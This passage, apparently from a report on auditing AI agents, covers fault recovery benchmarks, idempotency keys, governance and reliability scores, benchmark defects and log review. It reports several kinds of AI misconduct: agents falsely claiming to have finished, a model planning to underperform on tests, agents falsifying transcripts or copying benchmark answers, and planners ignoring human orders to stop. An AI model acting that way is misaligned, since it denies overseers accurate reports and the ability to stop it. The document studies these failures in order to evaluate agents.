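| New purpose, such as screening job applicants | Void for whether the safeguards are adequate | New audit against the standard for that purpose |

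Zhao and Zhao would count an agent with a new model as the same agent if its identity, memory and code continue. That is reasonable for deciding who owns its unfinished tasks, but an auditor should not extend her finding to the new model on that basis. The purpose matters because a safeguard can be adequate in one setting but not another. In Qin and colleagues' design, for example, a module that is acceptable in simulation may need human approval before it works near people.

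A full audit after every change would be impractical, since even a limited one can take weeks. But a company that decides for itself which changes are minor has the same incentive as the New York employers who decided that the hiring law did not apply to them. The auditor should therefore set measurable triggers for a new audit in advance in her report, such as a new model version, any new permission, or a reliable negative flip on a case that no upgrade may break. For smaller changes, the company can run the tests itself, and the auditor can later repeat a sample of them.

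As with drift, the tests should compare each new version with the last audited one, because small losses add up. If an urgent security repair has to go live before it can be audited, the company should restrict what the agent can do and set a date for the audit.

An audit's finding may still be unreliable after the agent is returned to the audited version. If the new model has been rewriting the agent's notes for a month, the restored version will act on a memory that the auditor never examined.

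## Measuring recovery from faults

A fault can interrupt an agent that has neither drifted nor been upgraded. Suppose an agent renews a customer's subscription and charges her card $1,200. The payment service takes the money, but the connection drops before its confirmation arrives. The agent sees only a timeout error, assumes the payment failed and charges her again, for a total of $2,400. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like this to introduce a benchmark for recovery.

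### Four ways to recover

The agent can retry by sending the same payment again. This is safe if the first payment never happened, or if the payment service can recognise the second request as a repeat.

An agent can sometimes undo a payment, for example by cancelling it before the bank processes it. But this is often impossible because, as Ding and colleagues point out, the agent does not own the systems it has changed. Restoring an earlier copy of the agent does not reverse the payment, and the restored agent may pay again if it does not know that it has already paid.

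If the agent cannot undo a payment, it can compensate with a new action, such as a $1,200 refund. The customer gets her money back, but she may have paid an overdraft fee in the meantime.

Finally, the agent can stop and ask a person, who can look up the payment in the service's own records. The renewal may stay unfinished until that person answers.

### How UndoBench works

UndoBench has 36 workflows in eight areas of business software, including payments, databases and messaging. Sah and colleagues define five points at which a fault can strike. In the payment case, they are:

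- before the change, when the request never reaches the payment service
- during the change, when the service has completed only part of the work
- after the change but before the confirmation arrives
- after the confirmation but before the agent saves its progress
- during compensation, when the refund itself fails

The main study covers only the lost confirmation. Each trial is a pair of runs that start from the same state with the same random seed. The control run has no fault. In the other run, the change goes through but the software drops the confirmation.

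Two programs then check the result. One examines the final state, such as whether the subscription is active. The other uses a log of every call to count the changes that took effect. The second check is necessary because the subscription would be active whether the agent paid once or twice. A run counts as a recovery only if the agent reached its goal with no missing or duplicate changes.

Sah and colleagues tested 12 workflows with two models, two harnesses, three recovery methods and 20 seeds, which makes 2,880 pairs of one control run and one run with a fault. The agent succeeded in 2,406 of the control runs (83.5%). In 1,124 of those pairs, it also succeeded in the run with the fault, so the conditional recovery rate is 46.7% (1,124 ÷ 2,406).

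Dividing by all 2,880 pairs gives 39.0%, which is misleading as a measure of recovery because it counts 474 pairs as failed recoveries although the agent could not do the task even without a fault. About half of these come from one storage workflow that no agent ever completed. Suppose that, without faults, one agent completes half its tasks and another completes all of them. If the first recovers from every fault in the tasks it can do and the second recovers from half its faults, both have an unconditional rate of 50%, but only the second has a problem with recovery.

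The conditional rate can mislead too, because each agent's score depends on which tasks it can do. An agent that fails all the difficult tasks in the control runs is judged only on the easy ones. Sah and colleagues therefore compared their two models on ten tasks that both could do. The smaller model recovered in 54% of cases and the larger in 45%, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

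### What idempotency keys changed

The simplest method, in which software repeats a failed call up to three times, produced duplicate changes in 512 of 960 runs (53.3%), and in 60% of the runs that renewed a subscription.

The second method added an idempotency key, a code that identifies one intended payment. The agent sends the same key with the original request and any retry. The payment service stores the key, so when it receives the retry it returns the first result instead of charging the card again. This works only if the endpoint, the address that receives the request, checks for keys, which was true in only three of the 12 workflows.

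Recovery rose from 40% to 100% for subscription renewals and from 65% to 100% for wire transfers. Agents already recovered every time on the third endpoint. Across all workflows, conditional recovery rose only from 42.8% to 53.5%, and 45.4% of runs still had duplicates. A third method, which kept a local journal of calls but could not check the outside service, did barely better than simple retry.

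The 10.7-point advantage of keys amounts to 86 extra recoveries, 76 of them in the two payment workflows. The other ten came from a database task, and Sah and colleagues attribute them to the database's own rule against duplicates. Their 95% confidence interval for the advantage runs from zero to 24 points, and the p-value after correction for multiple comparisons is 1.00. Running each workflow 20 times makes the result for that workflow more precise but adds no new workflows. A random draw of 12 workflows from these 12, with repeats allowed, misses all three that improved about 3% of the time (0.75¹²), which is enough to put the bottom of a 95% interval at zero.

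Keys clearly helped with payments, but 12 workflows are too few to show how much they would help in general. In a follow-up experiment, Sah and colleagues tested two stronger models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, on the same workflows. Conditional recovery was 33.2% when only three endpoints checked the keys, and 97.2%, with no duplicates, when all 12 endpoints did.

The main study used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, in simulated services with one fault per run. The follow-up shows that the gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault also appears in larger models. However, the duplicates under simple retry mostly result from a rule in the software, so they are weak evidence of how a model would act on its own.

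### When the fault strikes

Sah and colleagues also tested the same two stronger models with faults at other points. The table shows conditional recovery on the four workflows that the researchers could interrupt halfway through a change.

| Method | Before the change | During the change | After the change, before confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Idempotency keys, where supported | 77% | 0% | 46% |
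| Check before retrying | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Recovery is easiest when the fault occurs before the change, because there is nothing to duplicate, and hardest when the change is half-finished. The 26% comes entirely from one cloud workflow, in which the agent could see what had already happened and complete the rest. In another workflow, an interrupted program had left behind a lock file that the recovery method could not remove. Similarly, a payment agent could discover that a customer had paid but had no active subscription, and still lack permission to activate it.

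### Stronger models that decide for themselves

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) let the models choose how to recover. The benchmark, LIMBO, simulates payments, email, social media posts and three other services. Li ran 25,930 tests across nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

When the confirmation of an action was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in only 0.5% of tests. They usually checked whether it had gone through before trying again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends this check.

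Checking does not prevent a duplicate if the first request is still on its way. The agent looks for the payment, finds nothing and pays again, and then the first payment goes through as well. The same six models duplicated the action in 56% of such tests. The rate was 25% for GPT-6 Astra and 68% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Li proves that checking cannot fully solve this problem unless the delay has a known limit. Today, a first payment that will never arrive looks the same to the agent as one that will arrive tomorrow. If the agent would pay again today in the first case, it would also do so in the second, and the customer would pay twice.

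Waiting helps if delays are short. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking raised the success rate to 99%. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour's wait raised it only to 84%.

The protection idempotency keys give against duplicates does not depend on how long a request is delayed. LIMBO's payment service accepts these keys, and the strongest models almost always used them where they could. Most of the duplicates were therefore posts, emails and other actions without keys. When Li made every service accept keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused a delayed request's original key caused a duplicate.

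These results may overstate the models' performance, because every task included an instruction to do each action exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates after delayed requests rose from 58% to 71% in the six models Li retested.

Li also counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it. This rule is sensible for an auditor because the final balance would otherwise hide the mistake. The agent's own report is a poor substitute for checking the charges, since the agent reported that it had completed the task in 90% of the tests with a duplicate.

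### Justified retries and lucky ones

A reckless retry can still turn out well. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, therefore score whether the agent had good reason to retry separately from what happened afterwards. They give a model one decision after a timeout, then work out its result in each situation that fits what the model could see. Applied to the renewal, the number of payments would be:

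| Decision | First payment failed | First payment still on its way | First payment made but not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay again with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pay again with a different key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Stop and report that the outcome is unknown | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop and report success | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Paying with a different key is right in the first situation, but only by luck. The last two decisions lead to the same payments, but only one of them lets anyone know there is something to check.

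Liu and colleagues tested this with four software tasks. The prompt gave the model a valid key and sometimes mentioned a second, useless one. When they called the useless key a "candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna used the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions, retried unsafely in 11 and left 19 unresolved. When they called the useless key an "alternative key string", Luna used the valid key in 39 of 40. Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time.

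Across the three situations in the first test, Luna's 40 decisions produced 41 finished tasks with the correct result. Eleven of these came from unsafe retries, but a benchmark that checked only results would have counted all 41 as good recoveries.

### Recovery from an agent's own errors

In all of these tests, the researchers planted the faults. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examines faults that occurred naturally when agents wrote code to use simulated apps. An agent might write a program that puts an item in a basket, saves an address and places an order. If the last step fails, the first two have already taken effect, but the agent often rewrites the program and runs all of it again.

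Trofimov and Novikov confirmed 143 such cases in which they could also judge the outcome. They estimate that about 25% of recoveries left harm behind (confidence interval 16% to 34%). Of the 30 harmful recoveries, 20 duplicated something, four deleted user data and six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product, which an idempotency key would not prevent.

They also considered having software build the key from the content of each call, so that two identical calls count as one. This would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 cases. But it would also have matched necessary actions in 30 cases, because an agent sometimes needs to make the same call twice. For example, a customer who renews two subscriptions at the same price needs two payments. A key should therefore identify the intended payment, and the harness should keep it when the agent rewrites its code.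 Most of the cases came from older or small models and a single shopping app, so the 25% may not apply to current agents.

### What each benchmark counts as recovery

RecoveryBench, a 2025 benchmark, starts an agent from a saved failure and measures whether it eventually completes the task. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) reports tests of three GPT-5.6 models on it, with eight runs for each option (retrying, checking or replacing the agent), so one extra success raises an option's success rate by 12.5 percentage points. The options typically differ by only 5 to 10 points, so identifying the best one could take hundreds or thousands of runs.

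*Atomix* (2026) defines success more strictly, requiring that a run also leave no duplicates, leftover changes or unfinished compensation. An agent would fail if it requested a refund that never went through.

| Test | Fault | Strongest models | What counts as recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| UndoBench | Mainly a lost confirmation | Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM-5.2 | Goal reached with each change made once, in tasks the agent can do without a fault |
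| LIMBO | Twelve types, including delayed requests | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | Goal reached and nothing duplicated, even temporarily |
| RetryBench | Timeout | GPT-5.6 Sol | Justification, effects and completion scored separately |
| Trofimov and Novikov | Errors in the agent's own code | Mostly older or small models | No change that the task does not allow |
| RecoveryBench | Saved failures | GPT-5.6 models | Task eventually completed |

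An agent that pays twice and refunds the second payment could pass RecoveryBench but would fail LIMBO. Recovery rates from different benchmarks are therefore not comparable.

### The records that recovery needs

The agent, or the person it asks for help, needs some records before recovery starts. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, has the system store each intended action, such as a payment, before sending it. If the system finds no stored intention after a crash, it did not send the payment. If it stored one and can prove that it never began sending the request, it can safely cancel the payment. In every other case, it must treat the outcome as unknown until it has evidence such as a receipt.

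The record of the renewal should therefore include the customer, the amount, the idempotency key and the key's expiry time. The harness should save these outside the agent's working memory, because a restarted agent may otherwise invent a new key and pay again. The harness should then add any receipt, the result of each later check, and a link from each refund to the original payment. If the company also recorded the links between memories and actions that Ding and colleagues recommend, it could find every customer it needs to refund because of a false note about prices.

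UndoBench's log has separate fields for whether a change took effect and whether the agent received confirmation. After a lost confirmation, the first is "yes" and the second is "no". In a simulation, the benchmark can fill in both. A real harness can record only whether confirmation arrived, so an auditor also needs the payment service's records.

Because one field had stayed empty, Sah and colleagues' software at first wrongly reported that no run had made each change exactly once. Their log was detailed enough for them to recalculate the correct figures without running the agents again.

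### Telling a safe halt from a failure

An auditor cannot judge a halt by its result alone. In UndoBench, the method that checks before retrying had no way to check in seven of the 12 workflows, so it did not repeat the call. After a lost confirmation, this counted as a recovery in every pair whose control run had succeeded, because the change had already gone through and nothing more was needed. If a payment had never reached the service, the same halt would have left the subscription unpaid.

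The auditor should instead ask what the agent knew when it stopped. If a valid key was available, the agent could have finished the renewal safely, and the halt was unnecessary. Luna's 19 unresolved decisions were harmless but unnecessary halts of this kind. If the agent had no key and could not tell whether the customer had paid, it was right to stop.

She should then check what the agent did next. In a safe halt, the agent makes no further payment attempts and reports honestly to somebody who can find out what happened. An agent that stops and reports success fails this test even if the customer turns out to have paid exactly once.

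When an agent halts and asks for help, someone also has to respond in time. Li's simulated operator always knew the truth and answered within 15 minutes. In RetryBench, keys protect a retry for 24 hours. If a real agent with such a key asks for help on Friday evening and gets an answer on Monday, the key no longer protects a retry. An auditor should record a safe halt as an unfinished task until somebody resolves it, and count it separately from both recoveries and harmful failures.

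### Recovery after the agent resumes learning

If the agent learns from experience, it may repeat the fault even after the company refunds the customer and repairs the agent. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that update their own memory, skills, workflows or models as they work. It distinguishes between blocking a harmful event, repairing the stored information that caused it, and repairing everything the agent has since derived from that information.

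In the payment case, the agent may have stored the note "if a payment times out, pay again" and later used it to write a skill for booking hotels. Blocking the next duplicate payment would leave the note and the skill in place. Deleting the note would leave the skill, and the agent could still pay twice for a hotel room. The survey includes an attack in which a skill remained after the record it came from was deleted.

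A test straight after the repair may pass only because it didn't trigger the fault. If one payment in 1,000 times out, 100 test payments have about a 90% chance of including no timeouts (0.999¹⁰⁰). The company therefore has to cause a timeout deliberately, in hotel bookings as well as renewals. Chen and colleagues point out that a single successful attack proves an attack is possible, whereas a claim of recovery has to cover every place where the bad information could still have an effect.

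Even if the company finds and deletes every copy, the agent may learn the same lesson again, because sometimes a payment that times out really has failed and paying again works. Chen and colleagues warn that agents tend to keep whatever was useful locally, even though it may not be safe elsewhere. If the agent's learning process rewards completed renewals and ignores duplicate charges, it will favour the old habit.

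The company should therefore repeat the test after the agent has resumed learning, preferably several times. It could also give the same new tasks to a copy of the agent that never had the bad note. If only the repaired agent pays twice, the repair probably missed something. If both do, the learning process needs to change. Chen and colleagues reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence about the repair of derived information or behaviour after learning resumes, so there is no reliable estimate of how often a repaired agent repeats its fault.

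## Reporting these scores beside task success

A task suite measures how often an agent finishes its work. To measure drift, upgrade safety and recovery as well, a company can run the same tasks under different conditions. It can run each task normally, repeat it a few months later on the same version, run it on the old and new versions on the same day, and repeat it with a fault such as a lost confirmation. Since the tasks stay the same, a gap between two scores reflects the change in conditions. Results from separate benchmarks are harder to combine. AgingBench and UndoBench, for example, use different tasks, so a company cannot tell from the two results whether its agent's memory or its recovery needs more work.

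### A benchmark for robots

The researchers behind the robot-arm upgrade study have also designed a benchmark that reports such scores together. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, define seven things to measure beside task success:

- whether the robot uses only the capabilities it has permission to use
- whether it notices changed conditions, such as a failing sensor
- whether it recovers from faults without breaking rules
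- whether its rules still work in a new setting
- whether it keeps to its permissions after an upgrade
- how quickly it responds when a human overrides it
- whether its audit trail is complete

They group these into four scores between 0 and 1, for permissions (G_cap), recovery and changed conditions (G_rec), upgrades and new settings (G_evo), and accountability (G_acct). The combined score is normally a plain average:

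GovScore = 0.25 × G_cap + 0.25 × G_rec + 0.25 × G_evo + 0.25 × G_acct

In one scenario, a robot has to move a mug it cannot see. If it opens a cabinet to look without the approval its rules require, it completes the task but gets a permission score of 0.58. If it asks first and waits 1.2 seconds for approval, it also completes the task and scores 1.

Qin and colleagues tested four planners in a simulated home, with 25 scenarios for each of five dimensions. They did not test new settings or groups of robots. In about a fifth of the scenarios, no action could satisfy every rule.

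| Planner | Permissions | Recovery | Upgrades | Accountability | GovScore | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the action most likely to work | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 89.6% |
| Pursues task success only | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 89.6% |
| Writes code to control the robot | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 88.0% |
| Checks rules, versions and conditions | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 69.6% |

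The first three planners have almost the same task success, although their GovScores differ widely. Part of the fourth planner's lower task success comes from the override test, in which a supervisor told the robot to stop or change what it was doing. Two planners detected none of these orders and completed every task, while the rule-checking planner obeyed all of them and completed 52% of the tasks. A company that counts only finished tasks will therefore prefer a robot that doesn't respond to orders to stop.

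The recovery scores are almost useless for choosing between planners. All four planners scored about 1.00 but completed only 44% to 48% of the tasks that involved faults, because the score measures whether a robot kept to its rules while trying to recover. Qin and colleagues accept that these scenarios were not demanding enough.

They also wrote the rules and the correct answers, and the rule-checking planner has a component for nearly everything the benchmark measures. They have not shown that a robot with a high GovScore causes fewer incidents in real use.

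### Reliability measures for software agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines twelve metrics for four dimensions of reliability taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | Question | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | Outcomes, choice of actions, order of actions, use of time and money |
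| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change slightly? | Accuracy with tool faults, changed data formats or reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Does it know when it is likely to fail? | Three comparisons of its stated confidence with its results |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Share of tasks without a violation, and severity of the violations |

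Overall reliability is the average of the first three dimensions. For a task that the agent completes in a share *p* of its runs, outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that fails every time scores 1. This score means little without task success beside it, because an agent that always charges customers twice is perfectly consistent. An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task on which the runs disagreed at all, until readers reported the mistake. A regulator that had based a minimum score on the old formula would have had to change that minimum.

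The safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall average, because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still look good. But their safety score has the same weakness. An agent with a high-severity violation in 1% of its tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent with a low-severity violation in 4%. An auditor needs the counts behind the score. She also needs the right list of rules. The default constraints in Princeton University's *Methodology* cover personal data, destructive operations, rate limits and unnecessary access to data, so a company with a payment agent would have to add a rule against duplicate payments.

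Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports results for 15 agents on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. Over two years, accuracy rose steadily but reliability rose only slightly. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models before them. The tracker does not yet cover their successors. Tool faults hardly reduced most agents' accuracy, but rewording an instruction often did. A high score for tool faults means only that the agent still finished its tasks, and it may have made the repeated changes that UndoBench counts while doing so.

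The most accurate agent completed 80.0% of tasks and came third for reliability, with 0.85. The last agent completed 16.7% and broke a rule in about a third of its tasks, but still scored 0.69 for reliability. If a regulator required a reliability score of at least 0.65, this agent would pass.

The Princeton measures do not cover memory decay or upgrades. The survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends adding recoverability and governability for agents that keep a memory or act on outside systems. These additions would bring the list closer to Qin and colleagues' seven dimensions.

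### One score, a profile or a minimum

A company could combine its scores into one number, report them separately as a profile, or set a minimum for each. One number makes agents easy to rank, but somebody has to decide how many finished tasks make up for a broken rule. Qin and colleagues tried three sets of weights, and the order of their planners never changed. This is unsurprising, since the rule-checking planner led clearly on three scores and practically tied on the fourth. If task success were added and made up more than about 52% of the total, the planner that picks the action most likely to work would come first.

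The same thing happens with two invented agents that renew subscriptions. Stability is the share of tasks passed at the last audit that the same version of the agent still passes. Upgrade safety is the share of tasks the old version passed that the new version also passes. Recovery is the share of lost payment confirmations after which the agent finishes the renewal with only one payment and no help.

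| Score | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Stability | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Upgrade safety | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Recovery | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Average with half the weight on task success | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Agent B scores higher overall when the weights are equal, and Agent A scores higher once task success has more than 40% of the weight. The company that sells Agent A would therefore have a reason to recommend a high weight for task success. A profile shows a buyer that A finishes more tasks and B recovers more often, but the buyer still has to choose between them.

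Neither the averages nor the profile reveals what happened when recovery failed. Suppose the company tested each agent on 600 payments with a lost confirmation:

| Result | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Finished with one payment | 432 | 528 |
| Stopped safely and asked a person | 168 | 60 |
| Paid twice | 0 | 12 |

Suppose the standard requires 95% confidence that an agent pays twice after fewer than 0.5% of lost confirmations. If an agent makes no duplicate payments in *n* independent tests, its true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n* with 95% confidence. Agent A made none, and its limit is just under 0.5%, so it passes. Agent B paid twice in 2% of the tests, so it fails however high its task success, even though it has the better recovery score and wins with equal weights.

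The standard has to specify the confidence as well as the rate. If it required only "no duplicates in testing", a company could improve its chances of passing by running ten tests instead of 600. The standard also needs a minimum for finished renewals, because an agent that never pays makes no duplicate payments.

Regulation works best with a minimum score for each serious harm and a profile of separate scores for everything else. A buyer can still calculate an average to draw up a shortlist, as long as the report includes the separate scores and the weights.

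### When the test is at fault

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Reviewers had checked the tasks thoroughly before release, but Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28. In more than half of these, the instructions did not match the grader. For example, one grader required a database file to stay identical to the last byte, which the instructions did not mention. In 12 tasks, something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a website, had changed since release. Some tasks also had too little memory, time or disk space.

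Retesting 19 agents on the repaired tasks changed their scores by up to 12 percentage points and moved agents by up to three places, but the overall order stayed much the same (rank correlation 0.958). The score changes are a problem for minimum-score requirements, which depend on the score itself rather than the ranking. An agent could fail a 70% requirement on the old version and pass it on the new one without having changed.

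Changes in the tasks can also look like drift in the agent. If a website moves between the March and June tests, the score falls for a reason unrelated to the agent. Buchanan and colleagues check for this by running a known correct solution to each task. If that solution fails too, the task is broken. They trust this check more than language models' judgements, because cheaper models agreed poorly about which tasks had drifted (kappa 0.21 to 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The check can miss a change that leaves the known solution working.

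Scores also depend on the time limit. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in one harness than in another, but most of the gap disappeared when both had up to 32 times as much time. An auditor who reports a score without the time limit could mistake a slow agent for an incapable one.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, rechecked 150 runs recorded as failures on five benchmarks. They found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (confidence interval 10% to 22%). In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task but the grader rejected its work. In another 4.7%, the task was broken; one such task asked the agent to show the battery level of a simulated computer that had no battery. The error rate ranged from zero on one benchmark, where they checked 24 runs, to 22% on two others.

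Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks. At Dong and colleagues' average rates, about four of its 40 failures would actually be successes and two would come from broken tasks, which gives a corrected score of 64 out of 98, or 65%. But they did not recheck any passes, so some of the 60 could be wrong too.

Wrong passes are the greater danger for an auditor, and they do occur. Researchers at Princeton University found three ways their test setup could help an agent get the answers on GAIA: a file within the agent's reach contained the correct answer, file paths included the benchmark's name, and the agent could look up copies of the answers online. In many cases, agents went straight to a known online copy. The researchers have since closed all three routes.

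### Reading the logs behind a score

Most graders score a correct answer the same whether the agent worked it out or copied it from a website, so somebody has to read the logs. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that without logs, nobody can tell whether a score reflects real ability, will carry over to ordinary use, or hides harmful actions.

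A review of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench found faults in 25. Without the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that agents could complete five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The reviewers began with tasks that almost every agent failed, so they were much more likely to find faults that lower scores than faults that raise them.

They then looked at 13 sound tasks in which the customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Both models are old, and 13 tasks is a small sample. Still, a company would want to know this before choosing a model to handle refunds.

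Kirgis and colleagues give good answers to two objections. They tell researchers who would rather write better tests that no designer can predict every shortcut, and they tell those who think only the outcome matters that a test is meant to predict later behaviour. A shortcut that works only in the test is poor evidence of what an agent will do for a customer.

A harder objection to answer is that language models have to read most of the logs, and they make mistakes. In Dong and colleagues' study, two models read the same 150 runs and disagreed about the verdict or the cause in 74. Kirgis and colleagues think looking for one specific behaviour is much easier than carrying out a long task, and they want people to check a sample of the results. An auditor should therefore ask a narrow question, such as whether the agent paid before it had approval, and have a person confirm any violation.

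Grading work during a run can also distinguish an agent that lost its progress from one that never made any, which a final grade alone cannot do. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 tasks and graded the work every 30 minutes on a scale from 0 to 1. In 65 of 1,145 runs, the final grade was more than 0.05 below the grade at 30 or 60 minutes. Most of these runs were on games or puzzles, where later actions can damage earlier work.

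Li and colleagues also counted how often agents claimed to have finished, and 92% of these claims came from runs that never passed. The harness sent an agent back to work after each false claim, so a single failed run could contribute dozens of them. Even so, the agents' own reports were unreliable, as they were in LIMBO.

### When a score becomes a target

Once a regulator uses a score, companies will try to raise it. Sometimes this is what the regulator wants, as when a company moves to a payment service that accepts idempotency keys and duplicates fall both in the tests and in real use. But companies could also raise the score without improving the agent's behaviour, for example by training it on the published test cases or making it halt after every timeout. Qin and colleagues expect their scenarios with no perfect solution to make such gaming harder, but accept that it remains a risk.

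A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Kirgis and colleagues cite an evaluation in which OpenAI's o3 model planned, in its written reasoning, to answer physics questions incorrectly to avoid seeming too capable. The file paths in Princeton's setup contained the benchmark's name, which would have made the test easy to recognise.

Hidden tests prevent companies from training on the exact cases. For most of their new tasks, Li and colleagues show the agent six examples and keep three others for grading. They also check successful runs for signs that the agent reached the grader's files. An auditor could similarly write new payment cases for every audit, though an agent might still recognise from their style that they are tests.

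Log review may then help if the agent writes that it thinks it is being tested. But its written reasoning may omit this, and some agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified their transcripts.

Field data largely avoids the problem, because the agent is dealing with real customers. The auditor can compare the number of duplicates in the tests with the payment service's records. But faults are rare. If a company makes 20,000 payments a month and one in 1,000 loses its confirmation, it has 20 such cases a month and would need two and a half years to collect 600. Three months of records would still be enough to expose a large gap between test and field results. If an agent that made no duplicates in testing paid twice after 10% of real faults, the chance of seeing no duplicates in 60 cases would be only 0.2% (0.9⁶⁰). An auditor can therefore use tests to check a strict limit and field data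 to check that the tests were realistic.

### A one-page report

This sample covers Agent A after its upgrade. All the details are invented. A task counts as passed if the agent completes it in at least four of five runs.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Object | Renewal agent A: model 5.0, harness 61, payment tool 3.1, memory as of 1 September |
| Period | Tests from 1 to 14 September; live records from 1 June to 31 August, when model 4.8 was in use |
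| Auditor | Outside firm, assigned by the regulator and paid from a common fund |
| Standard | Payment policy 4: with 95% confidence, duplicates after fewer than 0.5% of lost confirmations; at least 85% of ordinary tasks passed |
| Task success | 460 of 500 (92%), with a limit of 30 minutes per task. Minimum met |
| Stability | Model 4.8 passed 440 tasks in June. In September it still passed 374 of these (85%) and 26 others, 400 in all |
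| Upgrade safety | Model 5.0 passed 380 of the 400 tasks that model 4.8 passed in September (95%). None of the 20 negative flips involved a payment or an approval |
| Recovery | 600 lost confirmations: 432 finished with one payment, 168 safe halts, no duplicates. Limit met, with no margin |
| Live records | 61 lost confirmations and no duplicates, according to the payment service. All concern model 4.8 |
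| Checks on the tests | Known solutions passed all 500 tasks. In a sample of logs, the auditor found two wrong verdicts among 20 failures and none among 60 passes, so up to 5% of passes could still be wrong |
| Not examined | Payments that arrive late; the model's internals; the model developer's own controls |
| Finding | Limited assurance that the agent meets payment policy 4 for lost confirmations, with the versions listed |
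| Weakness | Nobody at the company noticed the fall from 440 to 400 tasks. The head of operations must start monthly tests by 1 November |
| New audit needed | After any new model, wider permission or confirmed duplicate payment, and by 14 September next year at the latest |
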